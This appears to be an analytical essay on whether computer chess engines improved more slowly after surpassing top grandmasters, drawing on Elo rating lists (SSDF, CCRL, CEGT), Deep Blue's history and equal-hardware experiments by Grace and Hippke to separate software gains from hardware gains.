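# Does computer chess improve more slowly once programs are stronger than grandmasters?

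## The argument and the date at which programs passed the best players

Claude Shannon and Alan Turing worked out the first methods for computer chess around 1950, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and an ordinary smartphone now runs programs that no human can match. For much of that history, programs were measured against people and improved with their help. Grandmasters (holders of the highest title, which normally requires a rating of 2500) advised programming teams, their recorded games supplied openings and examples, and matches against them exposed the programs' weaknesses. One might expect progress to slow once programs are stronger than grandmasters, because grandmasters could no longer provide this help.

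### How an engine chooses a move

A chess program, or engine, combines an evaluation function with a search. The evaluation function scores a position without looking ahead. In the classical design, as Regan describes it in *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*, the score is measured in hundredths of a pawn. A knight or bishop counts for 300 to 350, a rook for about 500 and a queen for 850 to 1,000, with adjustments for king safety, piece mobility and pawn structure. Human chess knowledge enters mostly through the evaluation function, because somebody has to decide which features matter and how much.

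The engine searches by trying its legal moves, the opponent's replies, its own answers to those, and so on to some depth. It then evaluates the positions at that depth and works backwards, assuming that each side picks its best move. One move by one side is called a ply, and the number of positions grows exponentially with the number of plies. With ten moves available at each turn, *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022) counts 10,000 positions after four plies and 1,000,000 after six. Real chess positions offer 30 to 40 moves.

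Programmers limit this growth with shortcuts. Alpha-beta pruning drops a move as soon as one reply proves it worse than an alternative already found. It cannot change the answer, and at best it reduces the factor by which each extra ply multiplies the work from thirty-odd to about six. Late-move reductions bring the factor below two, but they are riskier because they search less deeply the moves that looked poor in an earlier round. Null-move pruning abandons a line if the opponent would still be in trouble after being given an extra move. Regan credits late-move reductions and null-move pruning with much of the gain in strength that came from software, and neither is a technique that a programmer would learn from a grandmaster.

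### How Elo ratings work

An Elo rating is a number for playing strength, and the difference between two ratings predicts a score. If a player leads an opponent by D points, the expected score per game, counting a draw as half a point, is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)).

A player's expected score, E, is 0.50 against an opponent with the same rating. It rises to 0.76 with a lead of 200 points, 0.91 with 400 and 0.99 with 800. The best humans have passed 2800, and the highest human rating is Magnus Carlsen's 2882, reached in May 2014.

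The rating formula uses only the differences between ratings, so adding 100 points to everybody's rating would not change any prediction. Games between engines therefore cannot, on their own, place engines on the human scale, and most engine ratings come from such games. Linking the two scales requires games between programs and people, and there have been few of those.

### The argument and what it predicts

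The argument runs as follows.

1. Strong players have less to teach a program once it plays better than they do.
2. Databases of grandmaster games stop helping, because the moves in them are weaker than the ones the program finds for itself.
3. Even-time games against top humans, with equal thinking time and the normal starting position, become too one-sided to show where the program is weak.

The conclusion of the argument is that progress slows once programs are stronger than grandmasters, and that further progress has to come from self-play (games an engine plays against itself or close versions of itself) and competition between programs.

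Under the Elo formula, a program is expected to drop only about one point in a hundred games against a player rated 800 points lower. A developer who relied on such one-sided games to find the program's mistakes would need a grandmaster to play a great many of them.

Parts of the argument have appeared separately in print. Slashdot's *Deep Blue vs. Kasparov 10th Anniversary* quotes Murray Campbell, one of Deep Blue's builders, from a *Wired* interview for the tenth anniversary of the 1997 match. He found matches between grandmasters and programs less interesting because grandmasters had so much trouble competing. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who worked on the evaluation functions of the engines Rybka and Komodo, told readers of the publisher Quality Chess in December 2013 that he had learned some of his own judgements were far off by seeing which changes raised an engine's rating. On the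 other half of the conclusion, *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) argues that where self-play can generate the training data, progress depends on computing power rather than the supply of human games.

The three premises are about chess knowledge, so they don't fully support a conclusion about progress as a whole. Programs also gained from faster hardware and from search techniques like the ones above. If human help supplied only a small part of the yearly gain, all three premises could be true without a noticeable slowdown.

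The argument makes predictions that could fail. The yearly gain in rating should fall around the time programs passed the best players. That fall should remain after accounting for changes in hardware, and it should be distinguishable from the flattening that the limits of chess would produce anyway. Gains should then pick up where self-play and competition between programs replace human help. A slowdown at the right time would not show what caused it. Steady progress would not refute the premises either, since a new source of improvement may have arrived just as the old one stopped working.

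### Other reasons progress might slow

Several other causes could bend the curve, and they differ in where they put the bend.

Extra speed may add less and less to a program's strength. In the 1970s Ken Thompson played versions of his chess machine Belle against each other, so that only the depth of search differed. According to Katja Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013), each extra level added around 200 points between ratings of 1400 and 2000, and less above that. The computer scientist Monty Newborn later found a similar slowing at greater depths. He and David Levy estimated in 1991 that searching one more level takes six times the speed. They also tried to show from the record of 1978 to 1989 that a level still added 200 points, but Grace objects that this would leave almost no room for software progress in those years, which is hard to believe. The slowing in Thompson's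 experiment appeared at a rating of 2000, which was about the level of the best programs in 1980 and some 500 points short of a grandmaster, so diminishing returns to depth give no reason to expect a change at the particular point when programs passed the best players.

Engine builders drew opposite lessons from experiments of this kind. In 1990 Hans Berliner and colleagues concluded that more depth without more chess knowledge would not produce a world-championship program in the foreseeable future. Feng-hsiung Hsu's group, which went on to build Deep Blue, projected a rating of 3400 from a search of 14 or 15 plies with extensions. Regan places the outcome between the two forecasts. Berliner's position resembles the argument here, since both treat knowledge as the main limit on progress. Deep Blue's victory does not settle whether this is right, because its team both improved the evaluation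 and doubled the search speed in the year before the match.

Programs may also be approaching a limit set by chess itself. Regan shows how draws could create such a ceiling. If an engine can draw at least one game in ten against any opponent, it scores at least 5%, and under the Elo formula no opponent can build a lead of more than about 510 points by playing it. If it can draw at least half its games, the maximum lead is about 190 points. Frederic Friedel of the chess publisher ChessBase puts perfect play at roughly 4000, which ChessBase's *Will Elo 4000 ever be exceeded?* treats as an estimate, not a proven limit. *Diversifying AI* (2023) calls it uncertain whether engines are near optimal play, since the leaders in the Top Chess Engine Championship were still getting stronger each season. A ceiling of this kind depends on the rules of chess, so self-play could not raise it, and there is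 no reason for it to be just above the level of the best human.

The ratings may be misleading. When two strong engines draw nearly every game, each scores close to one half, so a real improvement produces only a small difference in rating. The people who keep the lists also adjust them. The statistician Jeff Sonas, writing for ChessBase, explained a dip in the Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF) list in 2000 as a correction for ratings that had drifted too high. The association's chairman, Thoralf Karlsson, said at the time that the list gave the relative strength of programs under its own tests, not necessarily the ratings they would earn in tournaments against people.

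Finally, progress may slow because sponsors withdraw their money. IBM retired Deep Blue within months of its victory, and the team broke up. Newborn (2011), in *Beyond Deep Blue*, suspects that the company saw little to gain from winning again. Hsu set out to build a successor and approached Kasparov about another match, but neither the machine nor the match came about. This rival explanation is the hardest to separate from the argument. Beating the champion removes a sponsor's reason to pay just when the champion runs out of things to teach, so the dates alone cannot distinguish the two explanations.

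### When programs passed the best players

Programs took most of two decades to pass the best players. In 1988 Berliner's HiTech became the first machine recognised as stronger than 2400. Deep Thought, the forerunner of Deep Blue, was the first to beat a grandmaster, Bent Larsen, under regulation conditions, and it earned a grandmaster-level rating of 2552. It was still much weaker than the best players, as Kasparov showed by beating it in both games of a short match in 1989.

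Deep Blue first met Kasparov in Philadelphia in February 1996. It won the opening game, the first game a reigning champion had lost to a program at championship time limits, but lost the match 4–2. The rematch took place in New York from 3 to 11 May 1997. The score was level after five games, Kasparov resigned the sixth after 19 moves, and Deep Blue won the match 3.5–2.5. It ran on 30 computers holding 480 chess processors that Hsu had designed, so the result is weak evidence of what commercial programs could do that year.

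The 1997 match does not show that Deep Blue was stronger than Kasparov. Its score of 3.5 out of 6 corresponds to a lead of about 60 rating points, and a draw in the last game would have reduced that lead to zero. Newborn judges the two "essentially equal" in 1997. Regan estimated their strength from the quality of their moves, as evaluated by the engine Rybka 3. He got 2850 for Deep Blue and 2585 for Kasparov, with margins of error of 190 and 260 points, and found a similar gap in the 1996 match, which Deep Blue lost. However, the ranges overlap, and he grants that the method measures similarity to Rybka 3, which may overstate another engine's strength.

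Six years later, Sonas argued in ChessBase that top grandmasters and top computers were "dead-even", since neither side had won a match in five years and the last seven events against players rated above 2700 had all been drawn. He did not think computers would inevitably pull ahead, but they soon did. In 2005 the machine Hydra beat Michael Adams, one of the world's leading grandmasters, 5.5–0.5, though it ran on a cluster of 64 computers, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Rise of the Machines*. A year later the commercial program Deep Fritz beat the world champion, Vladimir Kramnik, 4–2.

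The research group AI Impacts has published two dates for when chess programs passed the best players. *Historic trends in chess AI* gives the 1997 match, while *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) gives 2006, when Rybka 1.2 was rated 2902 on the SSDF list, above Kasparov's peak of 2851. The later date is better supported because it rests on many games and ordinary hardware. But it compares an engine-list rating with a human one, which Karlsson had warned about, and the 51-point lead could easily be an error in the scale.

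### What the choice of date does to the test

Programs would have gained about 450 points between 1997 and 2006 at the rate of roughly 50 points a year that Grace reads off the SSDF record for 1985 to 2007. A date earlier than 1997 is also possible, since "stronger than grandmasters" could mean stronger than an ordinary grandmaster rated 2500, which would put the date in the late 1980s. But the best players were then still some 300 points ahead of the programs and there was still plenty to learn from them, so a slowdown in those years would be poor evidence for the argument.

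The three kinds of human help should also lose their value at different times. Advice and databases might stop helping around the time a program becomes as strong as the best players, but games against those players stay useful for longer. If the ratings of 2006 are right, Kasparov at his best would still have scored 43% against Rybka, and a program that drops 43 points in a hundred games gives its developers plenty to study. By 2022, *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* could put a top engine 665 rating points above Carlsen's peak, a gap at which the human's expected score is about 2%. The argument therefore predicts that improvement slows gradually over many years, and gives little reason to expect a sudden change. That makes it more plausible but harder to test, since a slow period at almost any time after 1990 could be taken as support.

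In 2008 the top rating on the SSDF list jumped by about four years' worth of ordinary progress, partly because the association had moved to faster computers. If programs passed the best players in 2006, the jump is awkward for the argument, because it came just when gains should have been shrinking. With a date of 1997, it can be read as a recovery from an earlier slowdown. The choice of date also determines whether the years from 1998 to 2005 count as before or after programs passed the best players. A slowdown that appears with only one of these dates is therefore weak evidence, whatever its cause.

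## What the rating lists show before and after

The SSDF's rating list, the oldest of the big lists, does not show progress slowing when programs passed the best players. Its top rating rose by about 50 points a year between 1985 and 2007 and by about 48 a year between 2006 and 2020, although it hardly moved for several years after 2008. Gains since 2020 look smaller, but the highest ratings have become hard to interpret. How far these figures can be trusted depends on how the testers produce them.

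### How SSDF and CCRL produce ratings

Testers play engines against each other, and a program such as Bayeselo then estimates the ratings whose predicted scores best match the actual scores. The open-source engine Stockfish 17.1 led the blitz list that CCRL (2026) computed on 16 May. It had played 3,086 games against opponents rated 76 points lower on average. The Elo formula predicts a score of 61% from that lead, and Stockfish had scored 62%.

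The SSDF plays slow games, with two hours per side for the first 40 moves and an hour for every 20 after that, according to Chessprogramming wiki's *Engine Rating Lists*. The two programs run on separate PCs, normally use their own opening books, and may think during the opponent's turn. An SSDF rating therefore applies to a program with a particular book and computer, and one engine can appear twice. In *The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2023-05* (2023), Arasan 23.4 is rated 3524 on a PC with an AMD Ryzen 7 1800X processor and 3439 on an older one with an Intel Q6600. The newer computer added 85 points, more than the list usually gains in a year and a half.

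CCRL's testers try to keep differences in hardware from affecting the ratings. They use general opening books of up to 12 moves, forbid thinking on the opponent's time, and adjust the time limit to the speed of the machine. According to Banks (2026), in *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*, the reference machine has an Intel i7-4770K processor, and testers calculate the equivalent time limit for a PC from how fast it runs Stockfish 10. A faster PC should therefore not change the ratings. Extra processors can still raise them, because CCRL lets some engines run on four or eight at once.

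The SSDF's games are also much slower than CCRL's blitz games. CCRL's blitz games allow two minutes plus one second a move, so an engine has three minutes for a whole game of 60 moves. At the SSDF, an engine has an average of three minutes for each of its first 40 moves. The SSDF therefore collects games slowly. It had 162,991 in total by May 2023, compared with nearly two million on CCRL's blitz list three years later. The SSDF's leader in May 2023 was Lc0 0.29.0, a version of the neural-network engine Leela Chess Zero, and its rating of 3610 was based on only 297 games.

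### Why ratings from different lists do not join up

Stockfish 18 has had at least three ratings in 2026. Schüle (2026), in *CEGT*, reported a February rating of 3612 on the Chess Engine Grand Tournament (CEGT) list, where the engine ran on one processor. The September tables from Banks rate it 3829 at Chess324 and 4093 at Fischer Random Chess, two variants that shuffle the pieces' starting squares. Combining these figures into one series would show a gain of 481 points within a year, even though all three ratings are for the same version of the engine.

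Part of the difference comes from the choice of a fixed point, which the Elo formula doesn't specify. Chess Engines Diary (2025), an enthusiasts' list built from 705,417 games, sets the engine Critter 1.6a at 3230 and rates every other engine relative to it.

Engine ratings are also only loosely tied to human ratings. Placing today's leading engines on the human scale requires a chain of comparisons back through earlier engines to the few that played people, and an error at any step shifts every rating after it. CCRL's margin of 10 points either way for Stockfish 17.1 accounts for luck in the games on its own list, but not for errors in that chain, which could be many times larger.

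The conditions on a single list also change. In March 2013, CCRL's fast list used a time limit of 40 moves in four minutes on an Athlon 64 X2 4600+ processor (Hair 2013, *Merger of the Also-Rans and CCRL 40/4*). The testers later cut this to 40 moves in two minutes on the faster i7-4770K. They began moving to the present limit of two minutes plus one second in January 2020, according to Ferdy's *CCRL Blitz conditions*. They kept the old games in the pool, so some engines' ratings combine results from both time limits.

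Testers occasionally shift all the ratings on a list. The SSDF lowered its ratings in 2000. At the start of 2012, all the top engines on the CEGT list lost around 200 points. Katja Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* attributes the drop to a change of method. The 2011 engines were still available, so the best available engine could not have become weaker. Comparing ratings within one list avoids some of these problems, and comparing them within one edition of a list avoids more.

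### Steady gains, a jump and a stall

In 1994, L. Stephen Coles estimated that the best computer ratings had risen by roughly 40 points a year since 1960. Grace describes the SSDF's progress from 1985 to 2007 as fairly smooth. Deep Blue's victory came in the middle of that period, in 1997, and no lasting slowdown followed. The correction of 2000 cannot have hidden a slowdown, because lowering the ratings would have made progress look slower than it was.

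The curve then jumped at the end of 2008, when Deep Rybka 3 replaced Rybka 2.3.1 at the top and the SSDF moved some programs from an Athlon 1200 to the Q6600. The new machine had twice the processor speed, four times as many cores and a 64-bit operating system instead of a 32-bit one. The SSDF's figures alone can't separate the effects of the engine and the hardware, but the top ratings on CCRL and CEGT also jumped when Rybka 3 arrived, and neither list had changed its hardware. The SSDF's jump was roughly 120 points larger than theirs, which is also how much the average program on its list gained at that time. Grace concludes that the new engine and the new computers each produced a large jump.

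After that, Grace found no further progress up to 2013. This seemed to support the argument, because if programs passed the best players in 2006, the stall came soon afterwards, when grandmasters should have been running out of things to teach. Programmers also had plenty of other help at the time. Robert Houdart, whose engine Houdini was then the top-rated program, credited the open-source engines Ippolit and Stockfish with much of its strength. Yet Grace found no recent improvement in the ratings to attribute to this sharing.

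However, the stall was partly due to how the lists were compiled. The gain of 50 points a year before 2007 came partly from new computers, and Grace estimates, with a lot of uncertainty, that hardware accounted for about half of all progress. After 2008, the SSDF kept the Q6600 as its fastest machine for the rest of the period she studied. By her estimate, the yearly gain would have fallen to about 25 points even if programmers had kept improving their engines at the same rate.

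That still leaves a gap between 25 points a year and zero, and unstable scales may explain some of it. Apart from the jump, the SSDF's top rating fell about as often as it rose, even though the best program available should not get weaker. Graham Banks of CCRL told Grace that the late jumps on his list most likely came from experiments with the rating method. Such shifts could easily hide a real gain of 20 or 30 points a year.

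Grace's own comparisons on equal hardware also show slow improvement between 2008 and 2013, after Rybka 3. On CCRL's slower list, Rybka 1.1, the best engine of 2006, was 204 points below the later Rybka 4.1 and 256 points below Komodo CCT, the top engine of 2013 on the same number of processors. Komodo was thus about 50 points stronger than Rybka 4.1. From 2006 to 2013, the best engine gained about 37 points a year without better hardware, although most of that gain came in the jump of 2008.

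A rating series can show that progress sped up or slowed down, but not why. Around 2008, a better engine, faster computers and changes of method all affected the ratings. Grace needed two other lists to separate the effects of the engine and the computers on the SSDF list. None of the lists records how much a grandmaster contributed to an engine.

### What happened after 2013

The stall did not last. *The SSDF rating list, 2020-07, in memoriam Tony Hedlund* (Sandin and Haworth, 2020) lists Stockfish 11 first, at 3558. Rybka 1.2 led the same list in 2006 with 2902, so the top rating rose by 656 points in about 14 years, or 48 a year. This is almost the same as the rate before 2007, even though the period includes the stall.

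Both rates include gains from new computers. By 2020 the association had moved its newest programs to the 1800X, which *The SSDF Chess Engine Rating List, 2020-12* (2020) describes as an eight-core machine running at 3.6 GHz. Subtracting the 120 points that the average program gained in 2008 and the 85 that separate Arasan's two ratings leaves about 450 points, or 33 a year, for better software. Grace's estimate for the decades before implies around 25 points a year. This adjustment is crude because it applies one average and one engine's result to the whole list, but it gives no sign that software improved more slowly after 2006.

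AI Impacts followed the SSDF series to 2018 and also found very regular progress, apart from the jump in 2008. But its test was designed to find sudden leaps and could have missed a gradual slowdown. AI Impacts also relied on year-end figures from Wikipedia that it had not verified.

Recalibration cannot distort comparisons within CCRL's blitz list, because CCRL computed the ratings of old and new engines together. In May 2026, Rybka 4.1 (released in 2011) had 3212, Houdini 6 (2017) had 3520 and Stockfish 17.1 (2025) had 3792. Rybka and Houdini both ran on four processors, so none of the 308-point gap between them, about 48 points a year, came from extra processors. The gap probably overstates the progress a little, because other engines had already caught up with Rybka by 2011. Stockfish was 272 points above Houdini, a gain of 36 a year, but it ran on eight processors. Grace estimated that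 doubling the number of processors adds 30 to 60 points, which would reduce the second rate to about 30 a year.

| Period | List and hardware | Change at or near the top | Points a year | Breaks and cautions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1985–2007 | SSDF; successive computers, the last an Athlon 1200 | Fairly smooth rise | About 50 | Ratings lowered in 2000 |
| 2006–2020 | SSDF; Athlon 1200, Q6600 from 2008, later the 1800X | 2902 to 3558 | About 48 | Two changes of computer |
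| 2020–2023 | SSDF; 1800X as the newest platform | 3558 to 3610 | About 18 | Few games and wide margins |
| 2006–2013 | CCRL's slower list; adjusted to an Athlon 64 X2 | Gain of 256 | About 37 | Experiments with the rating method |
| 2011–2017 | CCRL blitz list of May 2026; four processors | 3212 to 3520 | About 48 | Rybka 4.1 probably not the best engine of 2011 |
| 2017–2025 | CCRL blitz list of May 2026; four processors, then eight | 3520 to 3792 | About 36 | About 30 after allowing for extra processors |

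The periods overlap because no single list provides a consistent series from 1985 to 2026. The SSDF rows measure programs and computers together, while the CCRL rows come closer to measuring programs alone, so rates from the two groups are not directly comparable.

Stockfish's ratings suggest faster progress than the table, but they overstate how fast the best available program improved, because part of Stockfish's gain came from catching up with engines that already existed. In one pair of figures, its first version, from 2008, is rated about 2747 and Stockfish 18 is rated 3692. The difference of 945 points would mean about 55 a year. But Deep Rybka 3 took first place on the SSDF list in 2008, and even Rybka 1.1, two years older than the first Stockfish, was rated 2892 on CCRL.

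### The average since 1957

In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, Neil Thompson and colleagues studied programs from Alex Bernstein's in 1957, which played at the level of a novice, to Komodo 13.1 in 2019. They found an average gain of 37.6 points a year. The SSDF's figure of 50 covers a different period and uses different games, so the lower figure here is not evidence of a slowdown.

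Up to 2006, the ratings in the series come from games between programs and people. After that, they come from the World Computer Chess Championship, where programs play only each other, because the best programs had become too strong for human opponents. The source of the ratings therefore changes in the same year that the argument predicts a change in progress. If the trend shifted after 2006, it would be hard to tell whether progress or the rating scale had changed. The average yearly gain comes from a single straight line fitted to all 62 years, so it cannot show whether the gain changed after 2006.

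Thompson and colleagues also report that computing power explains 88% of the variation in ratings. However, computing power and programming knowledge both grew throughout those decades, so the 88% may include some improvement that came from what programmers learned. The figure therefore doesn't establish that human advice made little difference to the pace of progress in any period.

### Smaller gains at the top

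It is unclear from the table whether progress has slowed recently. The top rating on the SSDF list rose only 52 points between July 2020 and May 2023, or about 18 a year. But the margin of error for Stockfish 11 alone ran from 3516 to 3606, so the true gain could have been anywhere from close to zero to 33 points a year.

Stockfish 12 gives another reason to distrust this low figure. Released in September 2020, it used NNUE, a small neural network, to evaluate positions. The Stockfish team attributes a jump in strength to NNUE, and Doggers, in *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger*, puts the gain over Stockfish 11 at about 130 points. Yet on the SSDF list of May 2023 Stockfish 12 had 3549, 9 points less than Stockfish 11 had three years earlier. Luck and changes in the pool of engines may account for some of this. Slow games probably account for more, because with three minutes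 a move even the weaker of two top engines can usually hold a draw.

CCRL users have run into the same problem. Barua (2024), in *Why is CCRL Outdated when it comes to Stockfish?*, complained that Stockfish 16.1 ranked below a version from June 2023 on the slower list, and Stockfish 17 lower still. He took this to mean the site was becoming unreliable. But Banks warns that an engine's rating can fluctuate a lot early in testing, and when successive versions are only a few points apart, small errors can reverse their order.

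The top engines on the blitz list are also close together, with the first thirty on the CCRL list of May 2026 within 86 points of each other. Rybka 4.1 had drawn 43% of its games on that list, mostly against engines of its own strength, while Reckless 0.9.0, in joint fifth place, had drawn 90%. New versions can also take months to appear on a list. Stockfish 18 was on the CEGT list by February, but Stockfish 17.1 was still first on the CCRL list in May.

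The developers' own tests give higher figures. In January 2020 the Stockfish team put version 11 150 points above the version that had lost a match two years earlier to AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught program. That is 75 points a year, before the neural network arrived. Later releases brought smaller steps:

- Version 16 gained up to 50 points over version 15, according to the Stockfish team.
- Version 17, released in September 2024, gained up to 46 over version 16, again by the Stockfish team's own tests.
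- Version 18 gained up to 46 over version 17.
- Version 19 gained up to 44 over version 18, and NextChessMove's *Dev Builds » 20260905-0802* (2026) dates its release to 5 September 2026.

The last two steps total at most 90 points in two years, or 45 a year. This is well below the pace of 2018 to 2020 but close to the SSDF's long-run average. The developers' figure is not fully comparable with the SSDF's, because the developers quote the best result of their tests ("up to") and play each version against the one before. An engine can gain more against its predecessor than against a varied field.

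Programs have gained 18 points a year since 2020 on the SSDF list and up to 45 in the developers' tests, so whether progress has slowed depends on the measure. The timing of any slowdown does not fit the argument about losing human help well. Even on the later date, programs passed the best players 14 years before 2020, and the loss of human help should have reduced the gains long before then. The rising share of draws, which compresses ratings at the top, fits the timing better.

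## Tests of old and new programs on equal hardware

An SSDF rating measures a program together with its computer, so the list cannot show how much of its steady rise came from better software. Matches between old and new programs on equal hardware better isolate the effect of software. They show large software gains well after 2006, the later of the two dates for when programs passed the best players. They also show that extra speed adds fewer rating points as a program gets stronger.

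### How the tests work

A tester can run programs from different years on the same machine with the same thinking time, so any rating difference comes from the programs. The tester can also slow the newer program until the two score equally, which gives a ratio of speeds. If the new program needs only a tenth of the time to match the old one, its better ideas help as much as a computer ten times as fast. Speed here means the number of positions, or nodes, that a program examines per second or per move.

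The website NextChessMove (NCM) continually tests development builds of Stockfish, giving both sides equal time. According to NCM's *Dev Builds » 20251228-1355* (2025), each build plays 20,000 games against Stockfish 14. NCM has since switched to Stockfish 15 for its newest tests.

Katja Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* also used equal hardware to compare Rybka 1.1 and Rybka 4.1. The text gives the gain as 204 points, but the printed ratings differ by 210, a minor discrepancy. Nearly all of the gain came at once, so Grace warns against projecting it onto earlier decades, when improvement was steadier.

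### Stockfish at the speed of a 1990s computer

Hippke (2021), in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, slowed down Stockfish 8, a version from 2016, to see how well it would have played on older machines. CCRL rated it 3302 on an Athlon 64 X2 processor with 40 moves in 15 minutes, or 22.5 seconds a move, which is enough to examine about 17.5 million nodes. A computer ten times as fast examines the same number of nodes in a tenth of the time, so Hippke could run the test without an Athlon. He played Stockfish at full strength against a copy with half the time, subtracted the rating difference, and halved the time again.

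After twelve halvings, Stockfish examined about 4,300 nodes a move and its estimated rating had fallen to 1903. The first four halvings lowered its rating by only 14, 20, 28 and 35 points, while the last three lowered it by 277, 201 and 335. The early figures are uncertain because a 100-game match between engines this close has a margin of error of roughly 40 or 50 points either way. Chance could explain any one of the small losses, but probably not four in a row.

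Hippke then used published benchmarks to match these speeds to real computers. Stockfish 8 examines 6,200 nodes a second on a 75 MHz Pentium from 1995 and 71 million on an AMD 5950X from 2021. He concluded that the program would have reached Kasparov's level on a good home computer of 1997, whereas the programs of the day needed the computers of about 2006. In an earlier version of the experiment, he used general measures of processor speed and arrived at 1994 instead of 1997. He allows for an error of "a factor of a few" in matching speeds to years.

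On either estimate, programmers in 1997 still had a great deal to discover that did not depend on faster computers. The experiment does not show when between 1997 and 2016 they made those discoveries, and it cannot show whether grandmasters helped.

### Old programs on modern computers

Hippke also ran the opposite test, with an old program on a modern machine. He wanted to use the 1997 version of Fritz, but it cannot communicate with today's testing software. He instead used Rebel 6, a leading program of the 1990s that its author, Ed Schröder, had converted to the modern interface. Stockfish won all 1,000 games in the first trial. The Elo formula gives an infinite rating difference for a perfect score, so this result did not give a usable estimate of the gap.

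In a longer match on a rented server, Rebel drew 18 of 1,911 games against Stockfish 13, all with White, and lost the rest. This was enough for Hippke to estimate that Rebel was 941 points weaker, with a margin of error of 63. Stockfish 13 had a rating of 3630 at that speed, so Rebel's would be 2689. Rebel's SSDF rating on a 90 MHz Pentium in 1996 was 2415, so about 200 times as much computing power had added 274 points. The total difference between the old program on the old computer and the new program on the new one was 1,215 points. By this estimate, faster computers account for 23% of the progress and better software for 77%.

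The split is approximate because it combines an SSDF rating with a CCRL rating. The SSDF also lowered its ratings in 2000, so on the later scale Rebel's starting rating would probably be below 2415, with more of its gain due to the faster computer.

Comparing Stockfish 3, from 2013, with Stockfish 13, from 2021, avoids the oldest ratings and is more relevant to the argument about grandmasters. Stockfish 3 needed about 32 times as much computing power to match Stockfish 13, which is five doublings in eight years. Over the same period, home computers of similar price became about eight times as fast at running Stockfish. Giving Stockfish 3 eight times the computing power closed 189 of the 379 rating points between the two versions on the CCRL list.

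By this measure, software improved faster than hardware in a period that began at least seven years after programs had passed the best players. However, Hippke tested only fast games of 30 seconds or less. Stockfish 13 also already had a neural network, so the result provides little evidence about how quickly the older, hand-written evaluation was still improving.

The tests also bear on an old dispute among programmers over whether hardware or software has contributed more. With both programs on a modern machine, Stockfish led Rebel by more than 900 points. That is far more than a contributor to *Hardware vs Software*, a discussion on the computer-chess forum TalkChess, attributed to software. He thought better software might have added only a couple of hundred points, and that hardware had brought by far the larger gain. He also expected modern programs to be hundreds of points weaker at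 old speeds, and he was right about that.

The split between hardware and software depends on the period measured. Hippke found that faster computers accounted for about half the gain over ten years but only about 22% over 25 years. Over longer periods, each further doubling of speed adds less, and software accounts for a larger share of the gain.

### Programs adapted to bigger computers

A newer program may be better at any speed, or mainly at the speeds its developers wrote it for. To separate these two kinds of improvement, the AI researcher Paul Christiano offered prizes of up to $10,000 in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021) for an experiment with two matches. In one, the old program would run on the hardware of its day while the tester cut the new program's computing power until the two played equally well. In the other, the new program would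 run on modern hardware while the tester gave the old one more and more computing power.

A match on old hardware would measure improvement at the task the old program was designed for. A match on new hardware would also measure the advantage of being suited to a fast machine. Christiano illustrated the difference with a new program that could win with 1% of the old hardware, while the old program needed 10,000 times the new hardware to compete.

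Hippke's results suggest a difference in this direction. He found that Stockfish 13 could match Rebel while examining 20,000 nodes a move against Rebel's 16 million, a ratio of 800. Rebel was running at a modern speed, so this is not quite the match Christiano asked for. Nobody gave Rebel enough computing power to match Stockfish, but it gained 274 points from a 200-fold increase, or about 36 per doubling. At that rate, it would need about 26 doublings to make up 941 points, or tens of millions of times the computing power. The real figure is probably higher, since each doubling adds less than the one before.

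Newer programs also seem to make better use of extra speed. In Hippke's other experiment, Stockfish 8 lost 325 points when he cut its speed 128-fold and 500 points when he cut it 256-fold, while Rebel gained only 274 points from a 200-fold increase. Developers of modern engines run most of their tests in very fast games, but on current processors even those games allow a few million nodes per move. Programs can be adapted to faster computers using test games, without a grandmaster's help, so this source of improvement should remain when humans can no longer help.

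Differences in memory make it harder to separate software gains from hardware gains. In an October 2025 exchange in *The future of computer chess*, one TalkChess contributor argued that real algorithmic progress should fit into the 64 KB of program memory and 8 KB of working memory of an early-1990s chess computer. Another replied that programmers in the 1980s had an unfair advantage over Turing in 1948, so by the same standard there had been no software progress since 1948. The reply is persuasive, because a new algorithm can be a software advance even if it needs more memory than anyone had in 1991.

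Opening books, tables of solved endgames and learned evaluations can contain the results of huge calculations on large computers. Christiano wanted to exclude them if those calculations would have been unaffordable when the old program was current. This concern applies to the neural network in Stockfish 13, so some of Stockfish 13's 32-fold advantage over Stockfish 3 may come from the computers that trained the network.

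### What a doubling of speed is worth

In his first experiment with Belle, Ken Thompson played 20-game matches between versions whose search depths differed by one ply. The three-ply version scored 4 points against the four-ply version, which scored 5.5 against the five-ply version. He then played 20 games between each pair of versions searching from four to nine plies. Grace reports a gain of 200 rating points per ply, or about 77 per doubling of speed if each extra ply takes six times the speed. Twenty games are too few to measure the gain from any one ply precisely, but the smaller gains above a rating of 2000 appeared across the series.

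Later estimates vary widely. Grace cites a forum rule of thumb of 60 points for doubling the processor's speed and 40 for doubling the number of processors. The Deep Blue team planned on 200 points for a tenfold increase in speed, which is also 60 per doubling. In *The New Chess World Champion* (2014), Regan wrote that the accepted figure per doubling had dropped from 50 to closer to 30 over ten years. Blass, in *I wonder what is the thinking game that engines earn most elo*, puts today's figure for top engines at almost zero.

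Much of the disagreement comes from how strongly the programs were already playing. The engine Houdini 3 gained 303 points when its allowance rose from 2,000 to 4,000 nodes a move, but only 79 when it rose from 2 million to 4 million. Laskos, in *Scaling at 2x nodes (or doubling time control)*, summarised Houdini's results in a formula, where N is the number of nodes per move and the logarithm is natural:

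points gained from doubling ≈ 18,100 / (ln N)²

This gives 78 points at 4 million nodes and would give 42 at a billion. In *Doubling of time control*, another TalkChess discussion, a contributor fitted a curve to games that the engine Komodo played against itself. On this curve, going from one minute per game to two adds 109 points, and going from 15 minutes to 30 adds 58. Taken literally, the curve flattens out about 40 points above Komodo's strength at a tournament time limit of 40 moves in two and a half hours.

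In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, Neil Thompson and colleagues compared different programs rather than one program at different speeds. They found that ten times the computing power went with 242 more rating points, or 73 per doubling. The programs on faster computers were usually also newer, so the 242 points include some of the gain from better software. By their figures, computing power grew 38% a year. At 242 points per tenfold increase, that growth would explain 34 of the 37.6 points that programs gained each year, leaving less than 4 for software. This is hard to reconcile with Hippke's matches.

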